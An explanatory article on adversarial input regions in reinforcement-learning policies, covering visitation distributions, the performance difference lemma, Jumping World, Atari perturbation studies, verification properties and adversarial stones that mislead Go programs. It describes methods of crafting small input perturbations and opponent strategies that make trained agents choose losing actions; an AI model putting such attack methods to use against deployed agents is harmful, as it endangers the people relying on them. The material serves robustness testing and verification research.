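# Adversarial input regions that reward scores miss in reinforcement-learning policies

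## What a policy is and what its reward score measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have used it to train programs to play Go and Atari games and to control simulated and real robots. They usually judge a program by a single score, the average reward it collects over a batch of test runs. A program can come close to the maximum score and still choose plainly bad actions on a small set of inputs, because the test runs almost never produce those inputs.

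### Agent, policy and return

The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field, describes the interaction as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. It also receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The environment changes in response to the action and may also change on its own. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, while an observation may leave things out. For example, a robot with only a forward-facing distance sensor observes the wall ahead and nothing behind it. Papers often use "state" for both.

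A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Here it is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that takes a list of numbers and outputs a score or probability for each available action. A deterministic policy always picks the same action for the same input, while a stochastic one draws its action at random from the probabilities. Training adjusts the weights, and once it stops, the policy is a fixed function. Anyone can then compute its output for any input, including inputs that no run has ever produced.

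An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a win, a crash or a time limit. The return is the total reward of one episode, usually with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, that shrinks later rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

OpenAI gives two reasons for discounting, that a reward now is worth more than the same reward later and that an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge to a finite value. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a rule of thumb that the return covers roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps before the remaining rewards become too small to matter. So γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, and γ = 0.9 gives one of about 10.

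Two episodes of the same policy can have quite different returns, because the starting state, the environment's responses and the policy's actions can all be random. Training aims to maximise the expected return, written J(π) for a policy π. This is the average return over all the episodes that π could produce, with each episode, including the worst, weighted only by its probability.

### Jumping World

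Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a navigation task small enough for a program to check in full, and most of the later definitions are easiest to see in it. In Jumping World an agent crosses a grid towards a target cell. Obstacles appear in random places at each new episode, and the target moves too. At every step the policy receives eight numbers:

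- the agent's position, as two coordinates
- four obstacle sensors, one per direction, each of which reports whether the neighbouring cell holds an obstacle
- the target's position, as two coordinates

The policy outputs left, right, up or down, with no option to stand still. It has two hidden layers of 32 units each between its inputs and outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. The network is tiny by current standards, with roughly 1,500 adjustable numbers.

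The reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for any other step. Reaching the goal or colliding ends the episode, and the small penalty favours short routes. An agent that reaches the goal on its tenth move has an undiscounted return of 0.91 (nine steps at −0.01, then +1). One that hits an obstacle on its tenth move has a return of −1.09.

The position reading carries random noise of up to half a cell along each axis, so the network can tell which cell the agent is in but not where in the cell it is. Corsi and colleagues concede that this is somewhat artificial. They added the noise to make the input continuous, because on a purely discrete grid a disturbance can change the action only if it lands exactly on another legal input. The moves are exact, so "right" always takes the agent one cell to the right.

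The only safety requirement is that the agent must not move towards a detected obstacle. A policy can obey this rule using only the four sensor readings, without the position. Because the moves are exact, a policy that obeys the rule on every possible input cannot collide. Agents that never collided in testing still broke this simple rule on some inputs.

### How testers score a policy

Testers can't average over all possible episodes for any task of interest, so they estimate J(π) by freezing the weights, running N episodes and taking the mean of the N returns. They often also report a success rate, the share of episodes that reach the goal, and a collision rate. Corsi and colleagues ran each Jumping World agent for 500 episodes of 200 to 300 steps, or about 120,000 decisions per agent. The two rates need not add up to 100 percent, because an episode can end without a success or a collision.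 Some of these agents, for example, went in circles without reaching the goal or hitting anything.

Very different kinds of shortfall can lower the mean return by the same amount. For example, a Jumping World policy might normally arrive on the tenth move but collide on that move in one episode out of a thousand. The collision lowers that episode's return by 2.00, so the mean drops by 0.002. A second policy might never collide but make a needless two-move detour in one episode out of ten. Each detour lowers the episode's return by 0.02, so the mean also drops by 0.002. The collision rate would distinguish the two policies if the tester ran enough episodes to see a collision.

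### The states a policy visits and the rest of the input domain

Each of these figures, the collision rate included, is an average over situations that the policy itself brings about. The visitation distribution makes this exact: it gives how often each state occurs when a given policy runs. The discounted version, as *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) defines it, is

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s),

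where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, starting from the environment's own mix of starting states. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. (With continuous states, d is a density and sums over states become integrals.)

The expected return follows directly from d. The return adds up rewards step by step, but one can equally group them by the state in which the agent earned them. The discounted number of visits to s is d(s)/(1 − γ). Multiplying it by r̄(s), the average reward that the policy earns in s, and adding over all states gives

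J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) · r̄(s).

A state with d(s) = 0 contributes nothing to J(π), no matter what the policy would do there. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) calls the visitation distribution the "on-policy distribution" and notes that it is implicit in the objective of most standard on-policy training algorithms, which learn from the current policy's own runs. Training with these algorithms therefore emphasizes much the same states as testing does.

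The weight each input gets in the reward score also depends on the policy. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that a policy's actions affect which inputs it meets next, whereas an image classifier faces a more or less fixed stream of inputs. If a policy avoids narrow passages, for example, its reward score doesn't measure how it would behave in one.

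The input domain, unlike the set of visited states, is the set of inputs over which someone tests or verifies the policy. In Jumping World it can include every position reading, every target and all sixteen patterns of the four obstacle sensors. Four of those patterns have exactly three blocked directions, so they make up about a quarter of the inputs in a check over the whole domain. If each cell independently has a 10 percent chance of holding an obstacle, a randomly chosen cell has exactly three blocked neighbours with probability 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9, or about 0.4 percent. A policy that avoids dead ends will meet these patterns even less often, so a test run will include very few of them.

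Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the unvisited states into two groups. Off-policy states are those the agent does not normally reach but another policy in the same environment would. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy can reach. In their example, an agent starts from a fixed cell in a grid and must move one column to the right at each step. No policy can get to the upper left corner, yet an agent that started there could easily reach the goal. Testing a policy in the environment it was trained in covers only the on-policy states, and Witty and colleagues regard good performance on those as the weakest form of generalisation. *Explore-Go* (2024) similarly argues that an agent trained on a single fixed task has to act optimally only along the optimal trajectories, and that a policy optimal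 on those states alone is unlikely to generalise to other states it could reach.

Witty and colleagues tested a fully trained agent on altered versions of Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man in which the player collects reward by tracing the line segments of a board while avoiding five enemies. They changed the agent's starting position or filled in one to four segments beforehand. A filled segment leaves less work to do, so a competent player should lose little reward. In one example, a single filled segment cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude. Under both kinds of change, the agent mostly stood still and often ended the episode without crossing a single segment. The altered games were still playable, since agents trained on them earned 77 percent (filled segments) and 90 percent (new starting positions) of the original agent's normal score. The size of the effect may not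 carry over beyond this one game and 2018 network, but the researchers drew the changes at random and did not search for harmful ones.

### Wrong decisions, adversarial inputs and adversarial regions

A decision can be wrong in two senses. It may break a stated property, which is a checkable rule of the form "for every input in this set, the policy must not choose these actions", or it may be clearly worse than an available alternative under the agent's own objective. The standard way to formalise the second sense uses Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and V\*(s), the largest value of Q\*(s, a) over all actions. An action is wrong in this sense when its Q\* falls below V\* by more than a chosen threshold. In Jumping World, with the goal ten moves away, the threshold should exclude a two-move detour, which lowers the undiscounted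 return from 0.91 to 0.89, but include stepping into an obstacle, which lowers it to −1.

An adversarial input is an input on which an otherwise competent policy makes a wrong decision. This definition includes inputs that arise from noise or bad luck, although in much of the literature on neural networks "adversarial" implies that an attacker tampered with the input. The words "otherwise competent" exclude half-trained policies, whose errors are unsurprising because they err on nearly every input. Corsi and colleagues screened their agents by success rate for this reason.

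Such inputs rarely occur alone, because the outputs of a network like the one in Jumping World vary continuously with its inputs. If "up" outscores the other three moves at one position reading, it also outscores them at every reading close enough to it. An adversarial region is a part of the input domain that consists of adversarial inputs or is dense in them. In Jumping World, it might be a patch of position readings inside one cell where the network picks "up" when an obstacle is above and the target is in a certain corner.

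A wrong decision is also different from a failure, which is an episode that ends in a defined bad outcome. In Jumping World, each breach of the rule is a collision. In Corsi and colleagues' second task, a wheeled robot steers by laser distance readings and sets its own speed and turning rate. Its actions are less tightly linked to their consequences, and it can recover from one bad turn. Marzari and colleagues also point out that a policy may pass a local check at every step and still become unsafe as small errors compound.

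All this assumes that the reward expresses what the designer wanted. If it does not, an agent can do harm while pursuing its objective correctly. That is a separate problem, which the designer should fix by rewriting the reward. Suppose that the random obstacles in Jumping World completely wall off the target. Without discounting, 200 steps of wandering reduce the return by 2.00, while an immediate collision reduces it by 1.00 and ends the episode. A policy that drives straight into the wall then maximises its return while breaking the safety rule. If there is an open route to the target, however, a policy that hits an obstacle gets nearly two points less return than it could have. The reward already penalises this mistake, so the fault lies in what the network learned. To tell whether the reward or the learned policy is at fault when a property is breached, one has to compare the chosen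 action's Q\* with those of the alternatives.

### Three ways into an adversarial region

In the simplest case, the environment produces an unusual situation by chance, the sensors report it accurately, and the policy handles it badly. A rare arrangement of obstacles in Jumping World would be an example.

Noisy or altered sensor readings are a second route to bad inputs, even in ordinary situations. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, whose policy chooses between forward, left and right. Sensor noise shifts the input to some point in a small box around the true reading, and safety requires that the policy never choose "forward" anywhere in that box. Random noise lands on a bad point only by accident, whereas an attacker who can alter the readings can aim for one. In Jumping World, the position reading varies slightly at every step, so when an agent returns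 to the same cell, with the same obstacles and target, the network may choose a different move. Witty and colleagues distinguish their Amidar experiments from attacks of this kind because they changed the game and left the agent's perception of it intact. This distinction matters because a change in the real situation may call for a different action, while the right action stays the same if only the reading is corrupted.

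The third route is the behaviour of another agent. The observations are again accurate, but someone else now influences which situations arise. Amidar's five enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent that trains against them learns to expect them in particular places at particular times. Human drivers and game opponents don't follow a timetable, and an opponent may have good reason to look for the positions that a policy handles worst. Marzari and colleagues note that a verifier has to consider opponents' worst-case behaviour when they act strategically. The visitation distribution from earlier tests is then a poor guide to risk, because a state that occurred once in a million test steps can occur in every game against an opponent who knows how to reach it.

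## Why a high-scoring policy can still decide badly in rare situations

A mistake in a given state lowers a policy's expected return in proportion to how often the policy reaches that state. Kakade and Langford (2002) quantified this in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* by proving an identity now known as the performance difference lemma.

### What a mistake in a rare region costs

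The lemma applies to any two policies. If one is an optimal policy and the other is the policy under test, π, it reads

J\* − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)].

J\* is the best expected return any policy can reach, so the left side is π's shortfall. V\*(s) is the expected return from s under optimal play, so V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) is the loss from taking action a there once. This loss is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The expectation E averages it over the states π visits, weighted by the visitation distribution d, and over the actions π takes there. The factor 1/(1 − γ) turns the average per decision into a total per episode.

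The proof is short. Suppose that at step t the agent is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, earns rₜ and lands in sₜ₊₁. Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) is the average of rₜ + γV\*(sₜ₊₁), so the average loss at this step is the average of

V\*(sₜ) − rₜ − γV\*(sₜ₊₁).

Multiply by γᵗ and add up the steps. The last term of each step cancels the first term of the next, which leaves V\*(s₀) minus the discounted sum of rewards. Averaged over episodes, that is J\* − J(π). (Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, which doesn't affect the identity. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) has the proof in the unscaled form used here.)

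Now suppose that π makes mistakes only inside a region B, and that no single decision there loses more than Δ. The average loss per decision is then at most d(B) · Δ, where d(B) is the region's share of visits, and so

J\* − J(π) ≤ d(B) · Δ / (1 − γ).

Suppose γ = 0.99, d(B) is one in a million and Δ = 2, which is about the return lost in a Jumping World collision. The policy then makes 0.000001 × 100 = 0.0001 discounted visits to B per episode, or about one early visit in ten thousand episodes. Each visit lowers the return by at most 2, so the shortfall is at most 0.0002.

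No ordinary test would detect this shortfall. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.3 between episodes, the mean of 500 episodes has a standard error of 0.3/√500, or about 0.013, which is roughly 67 times the shortfall of 0.0002. Reducing the standard error to 0.0002 would take 2.25 million episodes. Even then, the tester would have to know J\* to notice the shortfall, and J\* is usually unknown outside toy problems.

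A high return does rule out frequent large mistakes, because losses are never negative and so can't cancel. If the true expected return is within 0.01 of J\* and γ = 0.99, the average loss per decision is at most 0.0001, and at most one decision in ten thousand can lose a point or more.

If d(B) = 0, the loss is zero. Changing a policy that is optimal everywhere to take the worst possible action throughout B leaves the distribution of its returns unchanged, so no number of test episodes will distinguish the two versions. An optimal return therefore does not constrain what a policy does in states it never visits. Kakade and Langford point out that a policy that is optimal from every state always exists, but it scores no better than one that is optimal only in the states it visits.

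The same mistakes lower the score much more if the policy visits B more often. For example, if new starting positions raise d(B) from one in a million to one in a hundred, the loss can grow from 0.0002 points per episode to 2.

### How training leaves these regions behind

Training, like testing, gives more weight to states the policy visits often. Policy-gradient methods, for example, adjust the network in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. That direction is a sum over states, with each state's term multiplied by d(s). In practice the agent estimates the sum from its own runs, so a state that never comes up contributes nothing to the estimate. Kakade and Langford describe the expected return as "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states".

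Their two-state example shows how this can reinforce itself. The initial policy spends 80 percent of its time in state i and 20 percent in state j. Learning in i makes the agent more likely to stay there, so it visits j less and learns less about it. The share of time in j falls as low as one in ten million, and the average reward stays flat for a long time. The agent in this example needs j to do better, so it has at least some pressure to return and may eventually do so. It would have no such pressure to return to a region it could avoid without losing reward.

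Value-based methods, such as the deep Q-networks (DQNs) often used for Atari games, have a related weakness. They train a network to estimate Q\* by reducing its average error over sampled experience. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes these agents' vulnerability to this averaging. Suppose the estimate is off by 2 on one sampled input in a million and exact on the rest. The average error is 0.000002, while the largest error is 2. Correcting the bad input would barely reduce the average error, but resistance to altered observations depends on the largest error.

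Exploration also usually narrows as an agent improves, because it mostly follows its preferred routes and makes fewer mistakes that lead it into other states. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the resulting training data "myopic", because successive states are correlated and may cover only part of the state space. Robot policies that learn from their own successful runs can similarly keep collecting data from starting conditions they have already mastered.

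This collapse isn't inevitable. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) checked for it by projecting the starting conditions from which a robot policy succeeded onto a few main directions of variation and measuring the area of the smallest convex shape around them. Over three rounds of self-training, the area grew from 79.7 to 94.5. This suggests that the outer boundary did not shrink, but a convex shape has no holes, so the measurement would miss a small region of failure inside it.

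The network outputs an action even in states that training missed, and weights fitted to other states determine which one. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) and *Explore-Go* illustrate this with four training tasks, each with its own background colour and starting position. A policy that only has to be right along its own routes can learn to choose its direction by the colour and still earn the maximum score. If the agent reaches a position it normally sees only with another colour, this rule may give the wrong move. Training on all reachable states breaks the link between colour and direction, which should also help with colours the agent has never seen.

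Value-based agents tend to extrapolate too high. They pick the action with the highest estimate, so they are more likely to act on an overestimate than on an underestimate. In a state it visits often, an agent corrects an overestimate after trying the action and earning less than expected, but it gets no such feedback in a state it never visits. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from a fixed dataset, describes how an algorithm can likewise assign unrealistically high values to actions that barely appear in a dataset with partial coverage. The usual remedy is to make the estimates for those actions deliberately pessimistic.

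Many game-playing agents train by self-play, against copies of themselves, so they practise only against opponents that this process generates. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, explain that self-play might still be expected to produce a robust player, because an idealised form of it converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and ordinary self-play tends to remove exploits that are easy to find. But self-play may fail to converge in games with cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found such a cycle in Go, where programs that beat professionals lost to an opponent that most amateurs can beat.

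### Experiments on coverage

If poor coverage is the cause, starting training episodes from more varied states should help. Kakade and Langford proposed this for theoretical reasons. If a fraction μ(B) of episodes start in region B, those first steps alone make d(B) at least (1 − γ)μ(B). With γ = 0.99, a region that gets 1 percent of the starts gets at least one in every ten thousand visits, which is a hundred times the share in the worked example.

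Witty and colleagues tried a crude version of this in Amidar. They trained some agents with 30 or 50 random actions at the start of every episode and compared them with an ordinary agent in the normal game, in states taken from human play or from other agents' games, and in five kinds of altered game. The agent with 50 random actions did better than the ordinary agent in every condition, and earned nearly twice its reward on the human states and in the altered games. When the only change was an enemy shifted along its path, it did nearly as well as an agent trained specifically for that change.

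More training of the usual kind did not have this effect. Witty and colleagues saved copies of the ordinary agent at 10, 20, 30 and 40 million training actions and compared them with the finished agent at about 50 million. Reward in the normal game went up with training, but the earlier copies did slightly better in altered games. Some smaller networks also did better there. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that even with unlimited data and computation, an agent would learn only to solve its training task.

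The improvement in altered games is informative because the agent had never seen those starting boards, which random moves in the normal game can't produce. We would expect this improvement from the background-colour argument. The evidence would be stronger if the same result held in more than one game.

Witty and colleagues also looked for direct signs of bad extrapolation by comparing the network's estimate of the remaining return with what the agent went on to collect. In the normal game, the errors were small and fell about equally on both sides of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated, and the overestimates were largest where the agent earned least. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the error is the estimate minus the actual return, so a low return automatically raises it. A separate measurement supports the extrapolation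 explanation, since the altered games the agent struggled with most were also those whose states lay furthest from the training data in the network's last layer.

More recent work shows that agents can fully cover small environments. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) trained agents to cover the state space before giving them any task. Its method, ROVER, reached every part of two test environments, a set of connected rooms and a maze, with substantially fewer samples than earlier methods. The final policy could then cover the space again with about a tenth of the samples, but an agent must still learn to act well in the states it visits.

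*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) comes closer to removing gaps in training coverage as a cause. It generated the reachable states of small planning problems, together with shortest paths to a goal, and tested the learned policies on larger problems. Some limitations remained, which the paper attributes mainly to representation and complexity. Roughly, this means the network could not express the distinctions that some problems require, which more varied data can't fix.

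### Fragile directions around ordinary states

Other researchers attribute the weakness to the geometry of networks with very many inputs. In their view, even if the policy has seen a state thousands of times, small changes to that state in particular directions lead to bad decisions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) begins with a simplified policy that scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs and takes the action with the highest score. If w is the list of weights for a bad action and ‖w‖ is its length, shifting the input by a small distance κ in the direction of w raises that action's score by κ‖w‖, because the small changes to the individual inputs all push the score up. The effects of a random shift of the same length mostly cancel out, so with n inputs it typically changes the score by only κ‖w‖/√n.

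Atari agents usually see four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so n = 28,224 and √n = 168. A shift in the right direction is about 168 times as effective as a random one. Korkmaz proves that such a shift can seriously reduce the return if the weights of different actions don't point in nearly the same direction and the best action's lead is bounded.

Deep networks aren't linear, so Korkmaz tested the idea on agents trained on six Atari games. Korkmaz picked one state from one episode, computed a small change that would flip the agent's action there, and added that same change to every frame of another episode. In another test, the state came from a different game. The change was so small that random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Impact runs from 0 (the agent's normal score) to 1 (the score from always choosing the worst action).

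| Game | Random noise | Direction from another episode | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

These are averages over ten episodes, computed with the more consistent of two methods for finding directions. With the other method, directions from another game had almost no effect in three of the six games, so directions transfer between games less generally than they appear to in the table.

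In JamesBond, the added change pushed many different decisions towards the same action, which kept the agent from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. Korkmaz takes this as evidence of "non-robust features", patterns that help the network choose well during training but that a tiny change to the image can imitate. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the shared directions as a sign that these policies have an approximately linear structure.

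The altered frames never occurred in training, but neither did frames with random noise, which did little harm. Poor training coverage alone can't explain this difference, so the direction of the change must also matter.

The evidence from larger, more natural changes is harder to interpret. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, made simple changes to the image without using the policy. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997 and shifting it by one pixel along each axis had an impact of 0.985, compared with 0.982 for a change optimised against the policy. Korkmaz concludes that sensitive directions are abundant. Limited training coverage explains these results about as well, because an agent that trains on a fixed screen never sees a rotated one.

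### What each account predicts

If coverage is the main cause, failures should cluster in states that the policy rarely or never visits. An arbitrary move into unfamiliar states should often cause a failure, without any search for a harmful direction. More varied starting states should reduce the problem, and having few inputs should not protect a policy. Witty and colleagues' results fit the first three predictions, at least in Amidar.

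The geometric account predicts failures very close to familiar states. Random noise should mostly miss them, one harmful direction should work in many states, and the problem should get worse as the number of inputs grows. More varied play should help little, since every new frame would have its own fragile directions. Korkmaz's noise comparison supports the prediction about random noise. In the 2021 study, directions computed on ordinary agents also worked on agents trained to resist altered observations, with impacts of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong.

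Jumping World is a useful test because its policy has only eight inputs. The square root of eight is about 2.8, so a well-chosen direction has little advantage over a random one. Corsi and colleagues still found adversarial inputs there, and these can be concentrated in regions so small that a standard evaluation would probably miss them. Adversarial regions therefore don't require high-dimensional geometry, although it may well be the larger problem for policies that work from camera images.

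Li and colleagues' theory suggests that neither kind of failure has to be permanent. Earlier work had shown that there may be no policy that performs optimally under every altered observation. Li and colleagues argue that a small alteration rarely changes which action is optimal, and that the states where it does make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks. If those states are excluded, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one. Fragile directions would then be a by-product of training on average error, and removing them need not reduce return.

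However, the theorem concerns the exact Q\*, which a real network can only approximate. Li and colleagues can't minimise the largest error directly, so they train on a substitute. They report better scores with and without attacks in Atari games and simulated robot control. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the largest error is small everywhere.

The account a tester accepts affects where they look for failures. A tester who tries unusual states with clean observations will miss the failures in Korkmaz's table. Perturbing observations only along the policy's usual routes won't reveal that the Amidar agent stands still when a single line segment is already filled in.

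## Stating what counts as a wrong decision and over which inputs

Before looking for failures, a tester has to define what counts as a wrong decision and choose which inputs to check. Failure-rate estimates, searches and proofs can't correct a bad choice of either, because they only evaluate the policy by that definition on those inputs.

### Rules on actions

A rule on actions consists of a precondition, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes outputs. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write one out for a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The policy receives five lidar readings, x₀ to x₄, where 0 means contact, and the distance and heading of the target, x₅ and x₆. It outputs a score for each action (y₀ for forward, y₁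 for left and y₂ for right) and takes the action with the highest score. At top speed the robot needs a gap of more than 0.05 to avoid a collision. The precondition for an obstacle straight ahead is

x₂ ∈ [0, 0.05], x₁ and x₃ ∈ [0.03, 0.08], x₀ and x₄ ∈ [0.95, 1], x₅ and x₆ ∈ [−1, 1].

In this box, the middle beam detects something very close, the beams next to it are short, the outer beams are clear, and the target can be anywhere. The policy must not choose forward for any input in the box, which means y₀ < max(y₁, y₂).

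A verifier searches for counterexamples, so, as Corsi and colleagues explain, the postcondition in a verification query usually encodes the negation of the wanted behaviour. Here the postcondition is y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂, which counts a tie as a violation. If no input in the box satisfies it, the policy does not drive forward for any input in the box.

This logic is easy to get wrong. The 2023 paper prints the condition as y₀ < y₁, y₂, which requires forward to score below both turns. A policy that scores forward 3, left 5 and right 1 turns left, as it should, but breaks the printed rule. The accompanying text describes the intended check correctly. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues makes a different mistake in a similar example. It defines the postcondition as the set of unsafe outputs but then writes max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which describes the safe ones. A verifier given this condition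 would report a violation if the policy turned away from the obstacle anywhere in the box, and would approve only a policy that always drove forward. Running the reported counterexample through the network would reveal the mistake, because the robot would turn.

Rules on actions are easy to test because checking one input takes a single evaluation of the network and no simulator, and existing verifiers accept such rules directly. But someone has to write the rules, using facts about the robot such as its size and top speed. According to the 2023 paper, earlier studies relied on three to five high-level rules, and writing rules for a four-legged robot with many joints may not be feasible. The Jumping World rule covers every possible collision, but Corsi and colleagues make no such claim for their wheeled robot's rules, so finding no violations there shows only that the policy obeys the listed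 rules.

### Bad outcomes in simulation

A tester can also judge the whole episode instead of individual actions. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that starts a simulated spaceship at high altitude with little fuel and checks whether it lands without crashing or running out. Software engineers call such a check a test oracle. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) used a probabilistic version for an agent that crosses a six-by-six grid while an adversary tries to collide with it. They asked how likely the agent was to reach its goal at all, and how likely within 100 steps.

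Judging a policy by outcomes measures what an operator cares about, and nobody has to know in advance which action would be a mistake. But the tester needs a realistic simulator, and a bad outcome doesn't identify the decision that caused it. There may be no such decision. If a spaceship has too little fuel for any pilot to land it, the crash is not evidence against the policy. Testers can discard some of these cases by checking whether a reference policy succeeds from the same start. Outcome testing also misses dangerous decisions that happen to end well, such as a robot making a dangerous turn and then recovering.

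### Stronger references and consistency checks

Neither method suits Go or chess very well, because no simple rule separates good moves from bad ones and the result may come a hundred moves later. Ideally the tester would compare each move's Q\* with that of the best alternative, but nobody can compute Q\* for these games. Testers commonly use a stronger player as the reference instead, often the same program with more search. Such programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network to decide which continuations to explore and to evaluate them. A move counts as wrong if, by the reference's estimate, it lowers the chance of winning by more than a chosen threshold.

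Comparing the policy's decisions with those of a reference can catch mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule against. But the reference makes mistakes too, and if it uses the same network as the policy, it may make the same ones.

A consistency check needs no reference. The tester changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and compares the two outputs. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) ran such checks on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays above human level and rates positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The rating should stay the same when the tester rotates or reflects a board without pawns, or mirrors a position. It should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move or the move Leela recommends. The table gives the share of positions in which the two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

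| Change | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirror the position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The 0.09 percent in the top row is about 180 boards. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move that allowed a mating attack. Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68 percent to zero after the move.

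If the two ratings differ greatly, at least one of them is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't prove that either rating is right, since both can be wrong in the same way. Gross and colleagues describe such relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a wrong decision, because Leela may misestimate its chances and still play the best move.

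Comparing actions directly can flag decisions that aren't wrong. If the target in Jumping World lies diagonally ahead, "up" and "right" may be equally good, so a policy that switches between them as the position reading varies has made no mistake. Some relations are also less certain than a symmetry. Gross and colleagues suggest doubling the gravity and expecting the spaceship to use more thrust. But their spaceship has no gravity sensor, so its policy will initially act the same from the same starting observation, and the relation only makes sense over a whole landing.

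In the Leela results, eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Deeper search is therefore a better judge than the program under test, but it still makes the same kind of error.

### Choosing the inputs

The widest input set is a box over all possible sensor values. A proof over this box also covers situations that nobody foresaw, but the box usually contains inputs that the environment can't produce. For example, AlphaGo Zero's network receives 17 grids of zeros and ones that encode the last eight board positions. Players add one stone at a time, so successive positions are nearly identical, and almost none of the possible combinations of zeros and ones can occur in a game.

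Testing only within a small ball around a real observation, usually defined by letting each reading vary by up to ε, avoids most of these impossible inputs. The result depends on which observations the tester picks, because balls around routine observations miss rare situations.

In simulation, testers more often vary the starting conditions, such as the spaceship's altitude and fuel. If the starting conditions are realistic, everything that follows is reachable, at least in the simulator. The set of all reachable states would often be the most relevant one, but computing it takes a model of the environment. In the 2026 survey, the corresponding property is that no run from a given set of starting states ever enters an unsafe state. The tester must also decide whose actions count when judging whether a state is reachable. Some positions arise only if someone else makes a few of the policy's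 moves, and researchers have disagreed about whether such positions are a fair test of a Go program.

### Meaningless stones in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for positions in which strong Go programs make mistakes that even a beginner would notice. They took positions from 99 recorded games and added one or two stones, without changing whose turn it was. Each stone had to be "meaningless", which they defined as changing the estimated chance of winning by at most 0.1 compared with a pass. They placed stones only on points that already clearly belonged to one side.

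Lan and colleagues point out that humans can't judge a program that plays better than they do. They used KataGo as the judge instead, the strongest of the four programs they tested, with 800 search simulations per move. For a mistake to count, the program under test first had to choose a sound move in the original position, within 0.15 of the best available. After the stones were added, its new move had to lower the chance of winning by at least 0.5. The original move also had to remain good in the new position, and the new move had to be bad in the old one.

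The added stones might fool the judge as well, so Lan and colleagues gave it a hint. If s′ is the altered position and V is the judge's estimate of the chance of winning for the player to move, they replaced V(s′) with

max(V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after the original best move)).

The second term uses 1 − V because the opponent moves next. This hint lets the judge detect mistakes even in a copy of itself.

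When the programs used their networks without search, the method found a losing move in 92 to 97 percent of games, depending on the program. Lan and colleagues then tested KataGo with search on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games. A search with a single simulation is the same as using the network alone.

| Simulations per move | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones | Winning chance misjudged by 0.5 or more, up to two stones |
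|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

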